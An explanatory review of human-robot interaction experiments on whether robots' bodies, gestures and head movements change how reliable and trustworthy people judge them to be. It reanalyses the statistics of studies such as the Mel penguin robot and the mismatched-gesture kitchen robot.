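# Do a robot's body and gestures change how reliable people judge it to be?

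## Reliability, trust and over-trust: what the experiments measure

Social robots deal with people face to face, through speech, gaze and movement. Researchers in human-robot interaction study what makes people trust them. One obvious factor is performance, or how well the robot does its task, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. Another is manner, or how the robot looks, sounds and moves while it works. Manner may affect people's judgments even when it doesn't change the quality of the work. It includes embodiment, which means having a physical body and not only a voice, text or a picture on a screen, and co-speech gestures, which are hand, arm and head movements that a speaker times to the words. Both encourage anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to a machine.

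Suppose two robots at railway station information desks speak the same sentences in the same voice, and each sends one traveller in ten to the wrong platform. One keeps still while it talks, and the other moves its head and arms. Do travellers rate the gesturing robot as more reliable, and should they? Identical error rates don't necessarily make a higher rating wrong, because "reliable" has several meanings. Travellers may also have started with inaccurate estimates of both robots, in which case the gestures could move their judgment closer to the truth.

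### Liking, engagement, reliability, trust and reliance

A traveller can enjoy talking to a gesturing robot and still check the departure board afterwards. Experiments therefore need to measure enjoyment of the robot separately from trust in what it says, although people often don't distinguish the two in everyday speech.

Liking is the simplest of these to measure. In the Godspeed questionnaires, participants rate the robot on a five-point line between two opposite words, such as "unfriendly" and "friendly". They rate competence on a separate line, from "incompetent" to "competent". Godspeed is widely used, but reviewers gave it 23% on a checklist of sound scale development in the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in an online catalogue of robot questionnaires. It lost marks partly because its creators had not tested statistically whether the items fall into the groups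 they assigned them to.

In *Explorations in Engagement for Humans and Robots*, Sidner, Lee and colleagues defined engagement as the process by which two parties begin, keep up and end their connection with each other. A typical item from their questionnaire is "How engaging was the interaction?"

A reliability rating is a user's judgment, given on a questionnaire, of how dependable or accurate a robot is. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a small talking robot and then asked them, among other questions, "What percent of the time was the robot reliable?"

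Trust is broader than reliability. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) reports general agreement that trust is an attitude, made up of beliefs and expectations about a partner in situations of uncertainty and risk. Researchers often split it into cognitive trust, the belief that the machine is competent and reliable, and affective trust, a feeling of closeness to it. Many questionnaires don't separate the two and use items like "I can trust the robot system", from *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a paper on robots that act on their own initiative.

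People rely on a robot when they act on its advice or leave a task to it. A questionnaire can measure only their intention to do so. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), for example, asked participants whether they would delegate a similar task to the robot again. To measure reliance itself, experimenters have to observe what people do. *Trust* (Law and Scheutz, 2019) surveyed 33 robot-trust papers from 2018 and 2019. Most used questionnaires, but in others, researchers counted how often people took over from the robot, handed it a task, followed its advice or otherwise changed their behaviour around it.

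These measures can give different results. Lewis and colleagues cite one study in which a robot's errors lowered people's ratings of its reliability, and another in which errors made no difference to whether people followed its advice. The tasks differed, so the results are only loosely comparable. Naderi and colleagues report a clearer difference within a single experiment. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that completed a delivery, failed at the next one, and then showed a sad face and played a spoken apology. Ratings of its warmth climbed back to the high 70s on a 100-point scale. Ratings of its competence and consistency, which had fallen to the low 50s after the failure, recovered only to the low 60s. Every participant saw the apology, so part of the recovery may be due to time alone, but that does not explain why warmth recovered so much better.

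### What "reliable" means, and to whom

Some questionnaires measure whether people think a robot is consistent, and others measure whether they think it is accurate. These can differ: a robot that sends every traveller to platform 4 is consistent but wrong for most of them. The items that Sidner and colleagues used with a penguin-shaped robot concern consistency, meaning whether it would work the same way every time. Heron and Lau include an item about accuracy, "I trusted that the robot would give me accurate answers."

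"Reliable" can also have a moral sense, describing a person who means well and keeps promises. This sense can easily affect ratings of reliability. The 16-item trust measure in Ullman and Malle's *MDMT* (2019) separates reliable and capable (capacity trust) from ethical and sincere (moral trust). Yet its reliability items, as listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), include "predictable", "consistent" and "someone you can count on", a phrase people normally use of a friend. A robot's friendly wave might well raise its rating on that last item without being evidence that the train times it gives are correct.

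An average trust score can hide whether perceived reliability changed. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, the trust score is the mean of ratings from 1 to 7 on four statements: the robot system is reliable; it is trustworthy and follows appropriate norms; I can trust it; I have confidence in it. If gestures raised the rating for norms by two points and left the other three unchanged, the score would rise by half a point, and a reader who saw only the score could mistake this for a gain in perceived reliability.

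The choice of items reflects a disagreement about what kind of thing people take a robot to be. Human-trust scales come from research on trust between people and cover competence, benevolence and integrity. Technology-trust scales cover functionality, helpfulness and reliability. Lankton and McKnight (2008), in *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, paired each belief in the first set with one in the second.

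| Human-trust belief | Sample item | Technology-trust counterpart | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | "is competent and effective" | Functionality | "has the functionality I need" |
| Integrity | "is honest" | Reliability | "is extremely dependable" |
| Benevolence | "acts in my best interest" | Helpfulness | "provides whatever help I need" |

Reliability in a machine thus corresponds to integrity in a person. People show integrity by telling the truth and keeping commitments, and a machine shows reliability by doing what it is supposed to do every time. Lankton and McKnight asked 362 students who used Facebook about both qualities in the site, and a model with six separate beliefs, including these two, fitted the answers best. Reliability and integrity correlated at 0.51, on a scale where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Students who found the site dependable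 tended to find it honest too, but many told the two apart. Lankton and McKnight warned that the beliefs might be harder to separate for technologies with strong human-like features, which a gesturing robot certainly has.

Nobody has settled whether measures of human-type or technology-type trust suit robots better. Tripp, McKnight and Lankton, in *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, proposed that the more human-like a technology is, the more human-type trust matters to users and the less technology-type trust does. The scale in *Mortal vs. Machine*, built to compare robots with human co-workers, leaves out benevolence on the grounds that current robots cannot show genuine goodwill.

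### Keeping manner apart from performance

Outside the laboratory, a robot with better gestures is often a newer and better robot, so users may be right to rate it higher. To isolate the effect of a robot's manner, an experimenter keeps performance equal, changes one cue, and randomly assigns participants to the versions. Any difference in average ratings beyond chance must then come from the cue.

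Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, showed 800 people videos of a travel assistant called Otto helping a customer plan a holiday. For each participant, Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, with one of four voices. The script was the same throughout and the planning always succeeded, so performance did not vary. The body made no significant difference to trust, on either the human-trust or the technology-trust scale. However, participants rated the speaker as more human-like than the robot, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that human-like cues raise trust. Participants also only watched the interaction and had no stake in Otto's answers.

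If every robot in a study performs equally well, the study also can't show whether gestures would lead people to overlook poor performance. Testing this requires varying performance and gestures separately. The simplest design has four groups: a still robot that is usually right, a still robot that is often wrong, and a gesturing version of each. Law and Scheutz describe an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues that varied the quality of advice and whether the adviser had a body in this way. Participants accepted bad suggestions more readily from a computer without a body than from a robot.

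Experimenters struggle to keep two robots equally good, since a talking robot mishears people and answers late. Many avoid this problem with a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants take to be autonomous. The operator can give both groups the same answers and make the same mistake at the same moment. Heron and Lau object that the method also hides the breakdowns that real users will meet, and they ran their own robot without an operator. Participants trusted it more when it reacted to signs of frustration or hesitation than when it only answered questions, at least where the speech link worked well enough. There was no clear difference in how accurately they solved the puzzles. But the responsive version also volunteered hints and clarifications, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of its warmer manner from the effect of the extra help.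 The study was also a small pilot, and dropouts disturbed the random assignment.

Researchers usually report the size of a difference as the effect size d:

d = (average rating with the cue − average rating without it) ÷ spread of ratings within the groups

The spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single rating from its group's average. If the average rating were 5.0 with gestures and 4.4 without, and the spread were 1.2, d would be 0.5. If the ratings also followed a bell curve, the average person in the gesture group would give a higher rating than about 69% of the people in the other group. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a percentage scale, but the resulting d contains no information about how good the robot actually was.

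### When a higher rating is over-trust

Calibration is the match between how far people trust a machine and how well it performs. Over-trust is trusting or relying on it more than its performance warrants, and under-trust is doing so less than its performance warrants. Lewis and colleagues trace accidents with automated systems to both over-trust, when people accept bad recommendations, and under-trust, when they ignore a system that would have helped them.

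A higher rating is not by itself over-trust, as an invented example shows. A robot answers 70% of questions correctly. Two groups of users estimate that percentage, first for a version that keeps still and then for one that gestures.

| Invented example | Estimate without gestures | Estimate with gestures | Actual performance | Error after gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 70% | 70% | none |
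| Group B | 70% | 85% | 70% | 15 points too high |

The gestures correct an underestimate of the robot's reliability in Group A and produce over-trust only in Group B. If the standard deviation of the estimates is 20 points in both groups, Cohen's d is 1.0 for Group A and 0.75 for Group B, so the effect is larger in Group A, where it is harmless.

The consequences depend on how well users would do without the robot. A member of Group B who would get 80% of the answers right alone, but believes the robot gets 85%, would defer to it and drop to 70%. A member of Group A who would get 60% alone would ignore the still robot, thinking it right only half the time, but would follow the gesturing one and rise to 70%. Real users seem to make a similar comparison between the robot and themselves. Lewis and colleagues cite a study in which the only thing that predicted reliance on an automated system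 was the gap between people's trust in it and their confidence in themselves.

Most questionnaires cannot be used to distinguish Group A from Group B. A rating of 5 out of 7 for "the robot system is reliable" does not correspond to any percentage of correct answers, so it cannot be checked against the robot's actual accuracy. Percentage items like those of Heron and Lau are better suited to this, provided that participants understand "reliable" as "correct". Even then, a group's average can be accurate when no individual estimate is. If a robot is correct 70% of the time, the mean estimate can be exactly 70% because half the participants said 50% and half said 90%.

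### Two rival predictions

One school of thought expects gestures to make a robot seem more reliable. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people apply the social rules they use with each other to computers that show social cues, mostly without thinking about it. In the classic findings that Haresamudram and colleagues recount, people thought better of a computer labelled as their teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. If robots trigger the same habits, people should give a robot that gestures like a competent speaker some of the credit they give a competent speaker, and rate it as more reliable even when its performance hasn't changed.

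The opposing view is that people judge a robot as they would any other machine: they want it to do its task, and they value efficiency, control and predictability. Gestures that don't help with the task should then not change the reliability rating. They could also lower it, by distracting people or, as Sidner and colleagues suggest, because a device with moving parts looks more complicated and more likely to break.

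The evidence for the social view has not replicated consistently. Haresamudram and colleagues mention a proposal that could reconcile the two views, which is that people treat a technology socially while it is new to them and stop once they understand it. If so, laboratory experiments in which people meet a robot for the first time would exaggerate the effect of its gestures.

A single rise or drop in reliability ratings can't show whether people judge robots by social rules or purely as machines. Social rules can also lower ratings, since a person whose gestures come at the wrong moment looks awkward or evasive, and a robot might too. Someone who judges robots purely as machines also has good reason to prefer one that points at the right platform, because pointing is part of its job. It would be more informative to test whether reliability ratings rise and fall with ratings of human-likeness,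 and whether the effect of gestures persists once people have seen how often the robot is right.

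## The penguin robot rated more reliable when it only talked

One early experiment on gestures found the opposite of what the social view predicts. In 2005, Sidner and colleagues published a study of Mel, a talking robot shaped like a penguin. One group met a Mel that moved its head and wings, and another met a Mel that moved only its beak. The first group paid the robot more attention and thought its movements more appropriate, but rated it much less reliable.

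### Two versions of Mel

Mel stood in one place and demonstrated IGlassware, a drinking glass that senses how full it is and sends the level to a special table. Mel had wings but no hands, so it talked each visitor through filling the glass from a pitcher, reading the display on the table and pouring the water back. It then offered to explain the electronics and how restaurants could use the device to sell more drinks. The conversation took three to four minutes. Mel led it throughout because its speech recognition could handle only short replies such as "yes", "okay" and "please repeat".

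The moving version turned its head to follow the visitor's face. When it mentioned something on the table, it usually turned towards the table and then back, and it moved its wings as it gave new information. Sidner and colleagues based the rules for where Mel looked on a video of a host demonstrating equipment to a visitor, and they acknowledged that one pair of people was limited evidence. In five minutes, the host in the video turned his head 82 times, and the visitor followed 45 of those turns.

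The other version found the visitor at the start, turned to face them, and then kept its head and wings still. It had the same script, and its cameras and speech software kept working. The researchers let the beak move in both versions because users in early trials found a robot with a motionless beak unconvincing as a conversation partner.

They randomly assigned 20 people to the moving version (the "mover" group) and 17 to the still one (the "talker" group). The participants were summer staff at a computer science laboratory and people from the surrounding community, aged from 20 to about 50. Only three had dealt with a robot before. The experimenter left the room once the conversation began, and nobody secretly controlled Mel, so any mistakes came from the software. All 37 finished the demonstration and then filled in a questionnaire.

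### Less reliable, but no less liked

The table gives the average scores. F compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the gestures had no effect.

| Measure | Mover group | Talker group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 3.84 | 5.19 | F = 13.77, p below 0.001 |
| Appropriateness of movement | 4.99 | 4.27 | F = 6.86, p = 0.013 |
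| Liking | 4.78 | 4.96 | no significant difference |
| Knowledge of the demonstration (share of answers correct) | 0.90 | 0.98 | no significant difference |
| Confidence in those answers | 6.17 | 6.10 | no significant difference |

Participants rated liking and confidence on a seven-point scale. If they rated reliability on the same scale, the mover group's average was just below the neutral midpoint of 4, and the talker group's was more than a point above it.

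People liked the moving robot about as much as the one that only talked, even though they rated it less reliable. The small gap in liking shrank when the researchers left out one participant in the moving-robot group who had trouble with the conversation. The gestures didn't affect how involved people felt, either. The only difference on that measure was between women, who averaged 4.84, and men, who averaged 4.48, and it was borderline (p = 0.057). Sidner and colleagues concluded only that men and women may interact differently with robots that move.

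The researchers took the four reliability items from earlier work by Cory Kidd, a co-author, who had compared a robot in the room with one on a screen. Two of the items are "I could depend on Mel to work correctly every time" and "I could trust Mel to work whenever I need him to." None of the four items is about accuracy, but the researchers treated the score as a sign of how much people would depend on the robot for information. The confidence scores give little support to that interpretation, because people in the mover group were as sure as the others of what they had learned from Mel, even though they rated it much less reliable.

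### An effect size of about 1.2

Sidner and colleagues reported averages and F values but no standard deviations, so d has to come from F. With two groups, the square root of F is t, which is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. The standard error is the spread within the groups multiplied by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Multiplying t by that same root therefore leaves the difference divided by the spread, which is d:

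t = √13.77 ≈ 3.71

√(1/20 + 1/17) ≈ 0.330

d ≈ 3.71 × 0.330 ≈ 1.22

The effect of gestures is d ≈ −1.2, negative because the group that saw gestures gave lower ratings. Dividing the 1.35-point difference between the groups' average ratings by 1.22 gives a spread of about 1.1 points, which is plausible for a seven-point scale. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person in the talker group would have rated Mel higher than about 89% of the mover group.

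That is a very large effect for a questionnaire, but a sample of 37 people is too small to estimate its size precisely. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to −1.9, so the true effect could be anywhere from moderate to enormous.

The paper also reports the wrong degrees of freedom for some F values. Degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating the spread. With 37 people in two groups there should be 35, or 33 if the analysis also includes gender and its interaction with the robot's version, as this one did. The paper gives 37 for the reliability result and 36 for several of the behavioural results, and neither is possible with 37 people. This matters little here, because d depends only on F and the group sizes, and p stays below 0.001 with 33, 35 or 37 degrees of freedom.

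Another, more worrying error is in the result for how often people faced the robot while speaking. The paper reports an F of 4.13 with p = 0.71, but an F that large would give a p of about 0.05, so one of those numbers must be wrong. The F and p for reliability, however, agree with each other. The estimate of 1.2 may still be slightly too high, because including gender in the analysis removes some of the variation within the groups.

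The reliability result is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers tested six questionnaire measures for the effects of the robot's version, of gender and of the two combined. With 18 tests, one could easily come out "significant" by luck, and a strict correction would require p below about 0.003. The reliability result, at roughly 0.0007, meets that threshold, but the result for appropriateness of movement does not. However, the researchers did not predict the drop in reliability. They had expected people to prefer the robot with gestures, and they described the work as highly exploratory.

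### More attention to the moving robot

In the videotapes, people paid more attention to Mel when it gestured. The mover group spent an average of 217.7 seconds with the robot, against 183.1 seconds for the talker group. While busy with the glass and the table, they looked back at it an average of 19.65 times, against 12.82. Both differences were statistically significant. Converting the F value for look-backs in the same way gives a d of about 1.3, so the gestures raised this measure of attention about as much as they lowered the reliability rating.

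Some of the extra looks came from the longer conversations. The averages work out to about 5.4 looks per minute in the mover group and 4.2 in the talker group, a smaller but still clear gap. Sidner and colleagues took the longer conversations as a sign of interest in the robot. They may be partly right, but a conversation can also run long because it is going badly.

Other measures of attention hardly differed. The two groups spent similar shares of the time in mutual gaze with Mel, and both faced it during at least 70% of their own speaking turns. People in both groups also nodded at Mel, one of them 17 times, although it could not detect nods in this study. Eleven of the 20 people in the mover group nodded three or more times, as did seven of the 17 in the talker group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

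This surprised the researchers enough to prompt a follow-up. In *The Effect of Head-Nod Recognition in Human-Robot Conversation*, Sidner, Lee and colleagues counted nods as a share of the moments when a listener might naturally nod. The rate was 20.8% in 20 sessions from 2003, when Mel could not recognise nods. It was 29.4% in a new group who did not know that Mel could recognise their nods, and 42.3% in another group who had been told and to whom Mel nodded back. Only the difference between the lowest and highest rates was significant. The researchers concluded that conversation alone is enough to make people nod at a robot.

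The nods fit the social view, but that view also predicts that people would rate the moving Mel as more reliable, and they didn't. People can evidently treat a robot as a conversation partner while doubting that it will work properly.

### Faulty gestures or moving parts

Sidner and colleagues offered two explanations for the low rating, and both could be true. Mel may have made some of its gestures incorrectly, or its moving parts may have made it look more likely to break.

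*Where to Look* (Sidner, Kidd and colleagues, 2003), an earlier paper on the same 37 people, gives the best evidence that the gestures were faulty. Mel misheard visitors, sometimes for several exchanges in a row, and lost track of their faces. When it lost a face, it turned to another person if it could find one, and otherwise towards the place where it had last seen somebody. The researchers saw individual gestures on the videotapes that needed improving, and they called their rules for gesturing "still very primitive".

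These faults make it doubtful that the two versions performed equally well from the visitor's point of view. Both used the same vision software, which presumably lost faces about as often in either group. But when the moving version lost a face, Mel's head could end up pointing the wrong way in the middle of a sentence, while the still version didn't move, so the visitor had nothing to notice.

The still version also had a visible fault. Its head stayed where it had pointed at the start, and Sidner and colleagues noted that in many cases it was therefore not looking at the visitor for most of the demonstration. But this fault was constant, and one of the four reliability items is about whether Mel would do the same task the same way again. A robot that always stares past its visitor could score higher on that item than one that tracks the visitor's face most of the time and then loses it.

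The talk also varied between visitors, who could accept or decline parts of the explanation. Four people in the mover group and two in the talker group never heard one of the sentences that the researchers had planned to analyse. This probably had little effect on the ratings, but a Wizard of Oz set-up would have removed this kind of variation.

The ratings of Mel's movements count somewhat against the idea that faulty gestures were to blame. The mover group agreed on the whole that Mel looked at them, and at the table, at appropriate times, which is unlikely if Mel made frequent and glaring mistakes. Still, with an average of 4.99, many people could have noticed something odd. The comparison with the talker group is also weak, because those participants were rating the movements of a robot that hardly moved, and some of them said afterwards that they thought it had moved. A better check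 would be to count the visible errors in each videotape and see whether the people who saw more of them gave lower reliability ratings. The researchers had the tapes and the questionnaires but reported no such comparison.

Moving parts could explain the lower rating even if Mel made no mistakes. Someone who sees a neck and two wings in constant motion may reasonably think of motors wearing out, especially when rating whether Mel would work "whenever I need him to." But the still version had the same neck and wings in plain view, so if moving parts were the cause, people must have been responding to seeing them move, not just to their presence.

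Separating the two explanations would take a third version of Mel whose gestures were always correct. If people rated it as reliable as the still version, faulty gestures would be the likely cause of the low rating, while another low rating would suggest that the motion itself was the cause. Sidner and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment could not distinguish the effects of appropriate gestures from those of inappropriate ones. They still predicted, at the end of their paper, that people would perceive robots as more reliable as their gestures became more sophisticated. That would follow if faulty gestures had caused the low rating, but if the cause was motion itself, more elaborate gestures could lower the rating further.

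The look-backs suggest another possibility, which the researchers did not discuss. Someone who looks at a robot more often has more chances to notice its mistakes, so the gestures may have drawn attention even to problems that both versions shared, such as a long pause after a misheard answer.

If visible mistakes do explain the result, the lower rating may have been closer to Mel's actual reliability. Mel sometimes failed, and the mover group, who gave it a middling score, could see some failures that were hidden from the talker group, who used the same software and gave it a good score. The gestures would then have given people evidence about the robot rather than biasing them against it, and people who met the still version would have been at greater risk of trusting it too much. Confirming this would require a count of Mel's failures and a question about how often people expected it to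 fail, and the study included neither.

### Larry, a robot that turned its head and pointed

No published study appears to have repeated the Mel experiment with new people and the same reliability items. The 2003 and 2005 papers report the same set of sessions, so they count as one result. Participants in the nodding study also filled in a questionnaire, but Sidner and colleagues omitted the results as irrelevant to nodding.

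The closest thing to a second test is an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, supervised by Charles Rich, a co-author of the Mel study. *The Effect of Gesture on Collaboration with an Autonomous Robot* (O'Brien and Sutherland, 2010) used a toy humanoid named Larry. Larry asked each participant to help it destroy an alien base by fetching a hatchet, cutting a cable and placing a bomb. It understood three spoken words ("affirmative", "continue" and "help"). In the gesture version, it turned its head to the participant before speaking and gestured towards the objects they needed; in the control version, it did neither. The analysis covers 26 people, 13 in each group.

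O'Brien and Sutherland found that gestures improved ratings of Larry's interaction skills (p < 0.001). They also reported better ratings of Larry as a collaborator, and called the result significant although p was 0.057. They found no clear difference in enjoyment or in how long the task took.

The result for interaction skills is weaker than it looks. The test treated every answer as independent, although one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Three of the 14 questions are also exact repeats of others, with identical scores, so the analysis counted those answers twice. Redoing the comparison from the raw scores in the project's appendix, with one average per person and no repeats, gives averages of about 5.5 without gestures and 6.1 with them. A standard t-test on those averages gives a p of about 0.06. The gestures may well have raised the ratings, but 26 people are too few to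 establish that.

One item in the collaboration section, "I could depend on Larry to work correctly every time," matters more here because it came almost word for word from the Mel questionnaire. The averages below come from the raw scores for this item and another from the same section.

| Item | Without gestures | With gestures |
|---|---|---|
| "Larry collaborated well with me" | 5.08 | 5.77 |
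| "I could depend on Larry to work correctly every time" | 5.69 | 5.46 |

The gesturing Larry scored better as a collaborator and very slightly worse on dependability. The effect on dependability (d about −0.2, 95% interval roughly −0.9 to 0.6) is far smaller than the effect for Mel, but with a single item and 13 people per group, a moderate drop or rise remains possible. The groups were also not well matched, since five of the six women were in the gesture group. Because the head turns and arm gestures always came together, the study cannot separate their effects.

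Both explanations for Mel's low rating would predict a smaller difference for Larry. Larry's gestures followed a fixed script and did not depend on tracking a face, so less could visibly go wrong. Larry also walked between obstacles in both versions, so the control group also saw a robot with many moving parts.

O'Brien and Sutherland ran 36 sessions but excluded ten in which Larry's software failed and the participant could not finish, so the sample was also missing the people with most reason to doubt the robot. The remaining 26 people, who had each seen Larry complete the task once, gave it an average of 5.6 out of 7 for working correctly every time. If more of the failures happened in one version than in the other, the exclusions would also have distorted the comparison between them.

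## Hand and head movements that accompany a robot's speech

Mel's gestures may have lowered its reliability rating because some of them were wrong, but Sidner and colleagues had no version with correct gestures for comparison. Salem, Eyssel and colleagues (2013) made that comparison with a different robot in *To Err is Human(-like)*. In one version, about half of the robot's gestures contradicted its words. People liked this version more than one that kept still, but they made four times as many mistakes when following its instructions.

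### A kitchen robot that pointed the wrong way

The 62 participants, aged 20 to 61, had almost no experience with robots. Their task was to help a friend who was moving house by unpacking nine kitchen items, such as a sieve, a vase and an eggcup, and putting them away. A Honda humanoid with arms and a head but no visible facial features explained where each item belonged. An operator in the next room started each instruction when the participant was ready, and the robot spoke the same sentences to everyone. Participants who didn't understand an instruction were to leave the item on a side table rather than guess.

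One group met a robot that didn't move. For the second group, the robot made 21 gestures that matched its words. It pointed to places, traced the shapes of objects and mimed actions such as opening a cupboard. For the third group, ten of the 21 gestures matched and eleven did not, so the robot might say "put it up there" while pointing down. The words alone were enough to complete the task in every version.

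| Measure | No gestures | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Liking (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Shared reality (1–5) | 3.23 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| Wish for future contact (1–5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Participants' rating of their own competence (1–5) | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.05 |
| Items not put in the right place | 2.78% | 2.65% | 11.12% |

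"Shared reality" was the average of three questions about how close people felt to the robot, how pleasant the interaction was and how much fun they had. The question about future contact was "Would you like to live with the robot?"

The robot with partly mismatched gestures scored significantly higher than the still one on all four ratings of the robot, with d between 0.8 and 1.0 (calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). Matching gestures did not significantly change any of the four, although shared reality came close (p = 0.06). The paper's abstract attributes all these gains to gestures in general, but the comparisons support this only for partly mismatched gestures. With about 20 people per group, however, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if d was around 0.9 or larger, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from matching gestures.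 It is also unclear whether people preferred mismatched gestures to matching ones. The scores suggest they did, but only the difference in the wish for future contact came near significance (p = 0.05).

The fall in task performance is clearer. The percentages fit groups of 20, 21 and 21 people who made 5, 5 and 21 errors respectively, or about one error per person with the mismatched gestures and one for every four people in the other groups. People seem to have noticed their errors, because those who made more rated their own competence lower (a correlation of −0.41).

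Salem and colleagues suggested that people preferred the robot that misled them because its unpredictable behaviour made it seem alive. Several participants told the experimenter that it was "cheeky" or was trying to fool them. Alternatively, people may have found its imperfections endearing. Mistakes can also raise a robot's score on the human-likeness scale, because the scale's ten traits include "distractible", "impatient" and "nervous". A participant who thought that the robot pointed the wrong way because it was distracted would have rated it as more human.

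Salem and colleagues did not ask people whether the robot was reliable, accurate or competent, or whether they trusted it. ("Trusting" is one of the ten traits, but it describes a robot that trusts others.) This is unfortunate, because they designed the mismatched version specifically to make the gestures less reliable. People may have liked the robot more while thinking it less reliable, since ratings of liking and reliability had already diverged for Mel. But they may also have forgiven its mistakes altogether. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 68% of participants who worked with an attentive but poorly performing robot reported high cognitive trust in it.

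The experiment also can't separate the effect of arm gestures from that of head movements. In both gesturing versions, the robot looked in the direction of its gestures, while the still version had no gaze behaviour.

### A bow after wrong answers

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) did ask about dependability in a later experiment on head movement, reported in *Interaction Design for AI Interfaces and Robots Incorporating Motion*. They had 193 people in Japan take turns with a small robot called Sota at two-digit addition and subtraction. Sota answered perfectly in the first of three rounds, then got three of its five answers wrong in each of the other two. After each of those two rounds, participants watched a 15-second video in which Sota admitted its mistakes and apologized.

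The robot Sota apologised to a control group without moving, and to the other participants while bowing its head at constant speed, abruptly, or with a motion recorded from a person. Participants then estimated what percentage of the time the robot was dependable, acted consistently and showed similar qualities, and the researchers combined the answers into a trust score.

Trust fell after the errors in every version. In the third round, however, trust was significantly higher among people who had seen the constant or abrupt bow than among those who had seen no movement. The human-like bow made no significant difference. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that movement raises trust by making a robot seem more like a person. Maehigashi and Yamada suggested that human-like motion looked out of place on a robot like Sota, but they did not ask participants whether it did. They also reported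 no direct test of the human-like bow against the other two, so it may not have been worse.

People also did not trust the robot more simply because they found its movement pleasant. In a separate test, 186 people watched lines open and close on a screen and tended to find abrupt motion unpleasant, though such lines are very different from a bowing robot.

Sota's accuracy on the sums was the same in all four versions, so the bow changed people's trust without any change in performance. After the errors, Sota was right 40% of the time, but the researchers did not compare people's ratings with that figure, so the bow may have caused over-trust or corrected under-trust.

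Maehigashi and Yamada also cite a 2024 experiment, by Maehigashi and others, in which a robot that moved its head during a visual task gained more trust than one that kept still. The two results suggest that Mel's low rating was not the usual effect of movement. But Sota made only a single bow, on video, and could not lose track of a person's face because it was not tracking one.

### Gestures that make a robot look selfish

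Other gestures lower trust even when the robot makes them correctly. The clearest case is an experiment with Nexi, a humanoid with a movable face, arms and hands. The experiment began with a study of people, in which 86 students talked in pairs for five minutes, either face to face or by online chat, and then played a game for money. Each player had four tokens, each worth $1 if kept and $2 to the partner if given away. If both players gave away all their tokens, each would leave with $8, but a player who kept all four and received all four of the partner's would leave with $12.

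The researchers coded 12 kinds of movement in the recordings of the face-to-face conversations. Students who more often touched their hands, touched their face, crossed their arms and leaned away gave fewer tokens and received fewer from their partners. None of the four movements predicted this alone. The researchers had picked this combination partly by looking at the results, so it needed a new test. A robot can be programmed to make specific movements for such a test, whereas people can't reliably make some small movements while suppressing others.

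In the second study, 64 people each talked with Nexi for ten minutes and then played the same game with it. With 31 participants, Nexi made each of the four suspicious movements between one and three times. With the other 33, it made ordinary conversational gestures instead. Nexi moved about the same amount in both versions, so they differed mainly in the kind of gesture. Two people operated the robot in a Wizard of Oz set-up. One supplied the voice and head movements without knowing which version the participant was seeing, and the other controlled the arms and torso.

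People who saw the suspicious movements rated Nexi about three-quarters of a point less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Those who trusted it less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. The movements had no detectable effect on how much people liked Nexi.

However, the trust that fell was in Nexi's intentions, not its dependability. Participants had to guess whether Nexi would be generous or selfish. Giving away tokens takes no skill, and they had no record of Nexi's work to judge. A robot that kept all four tokens in every game would be selfish but perfectly dependable. In the terms of Ullman and Malle's questionnaire, the game concerns moral trust, not capacity trust.

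Someone who thought Nexi was selfish might still believe the train times it gave, since a robot at an information desk gains nothing by sending people to the wrong platform. The same movements could matter more in a robot that sells tickets and might recommend an expensive one. People who suspect a robot's intentions might also doubt its competence, but the experiment had no separate question about reliability to test this.

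### Is a more human hand more trusted?

If people trust gesturing robots because the robots seem human, the people who find a robot most human-like should also trust it most. Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans vs. Robots* by showing each of 106 students videos of one of three hands: a person's hand, a robotic hand with five separately moving fingers, or a three-fingered gripper. All three had the same bright green covering. The videos had no speech, so any effect came from the hand alone.

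In most of the 48 trials, the hand pointed at one of two boxes. The hand then disappeared, and the student saw only the boxes for three seconds before a feathered wand popped out of one of them. An eye tracker recorded where the student looked during the wait, which showed whether they expected the wand to appear where the hand had pointed.

| Hand | Looking at the indicated box | Looking at the other box | Perceived human-likeness (1–5) | Trust (1–7) |
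|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 496 ms | 338 ms | 3.11 | 3.48 |
| Five-fingered robot | 359 ms | 209 ms | 2.13 | 3.92 |
| Three-fingered gripper | 435 ms | 359 ms | 2.07 | 3.40 |

Students looked significantly longer at the indicated box after seeing the human hand (p = 0.03) or the five-fingered robot hand (p = 0.039), but not after seeing the gripper (p = 0.286). Merwin and colleagues concluded that students used the first two hands' pointing and ignored the gripper's. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the gripper group also looked longer at the indicated box, by about half as much, and the two positive results would not remain significant after a strict correction for three comparisons. The gripper also had no separate index finger to extend, so it pointed with its whole hand, which may have been harder to read.

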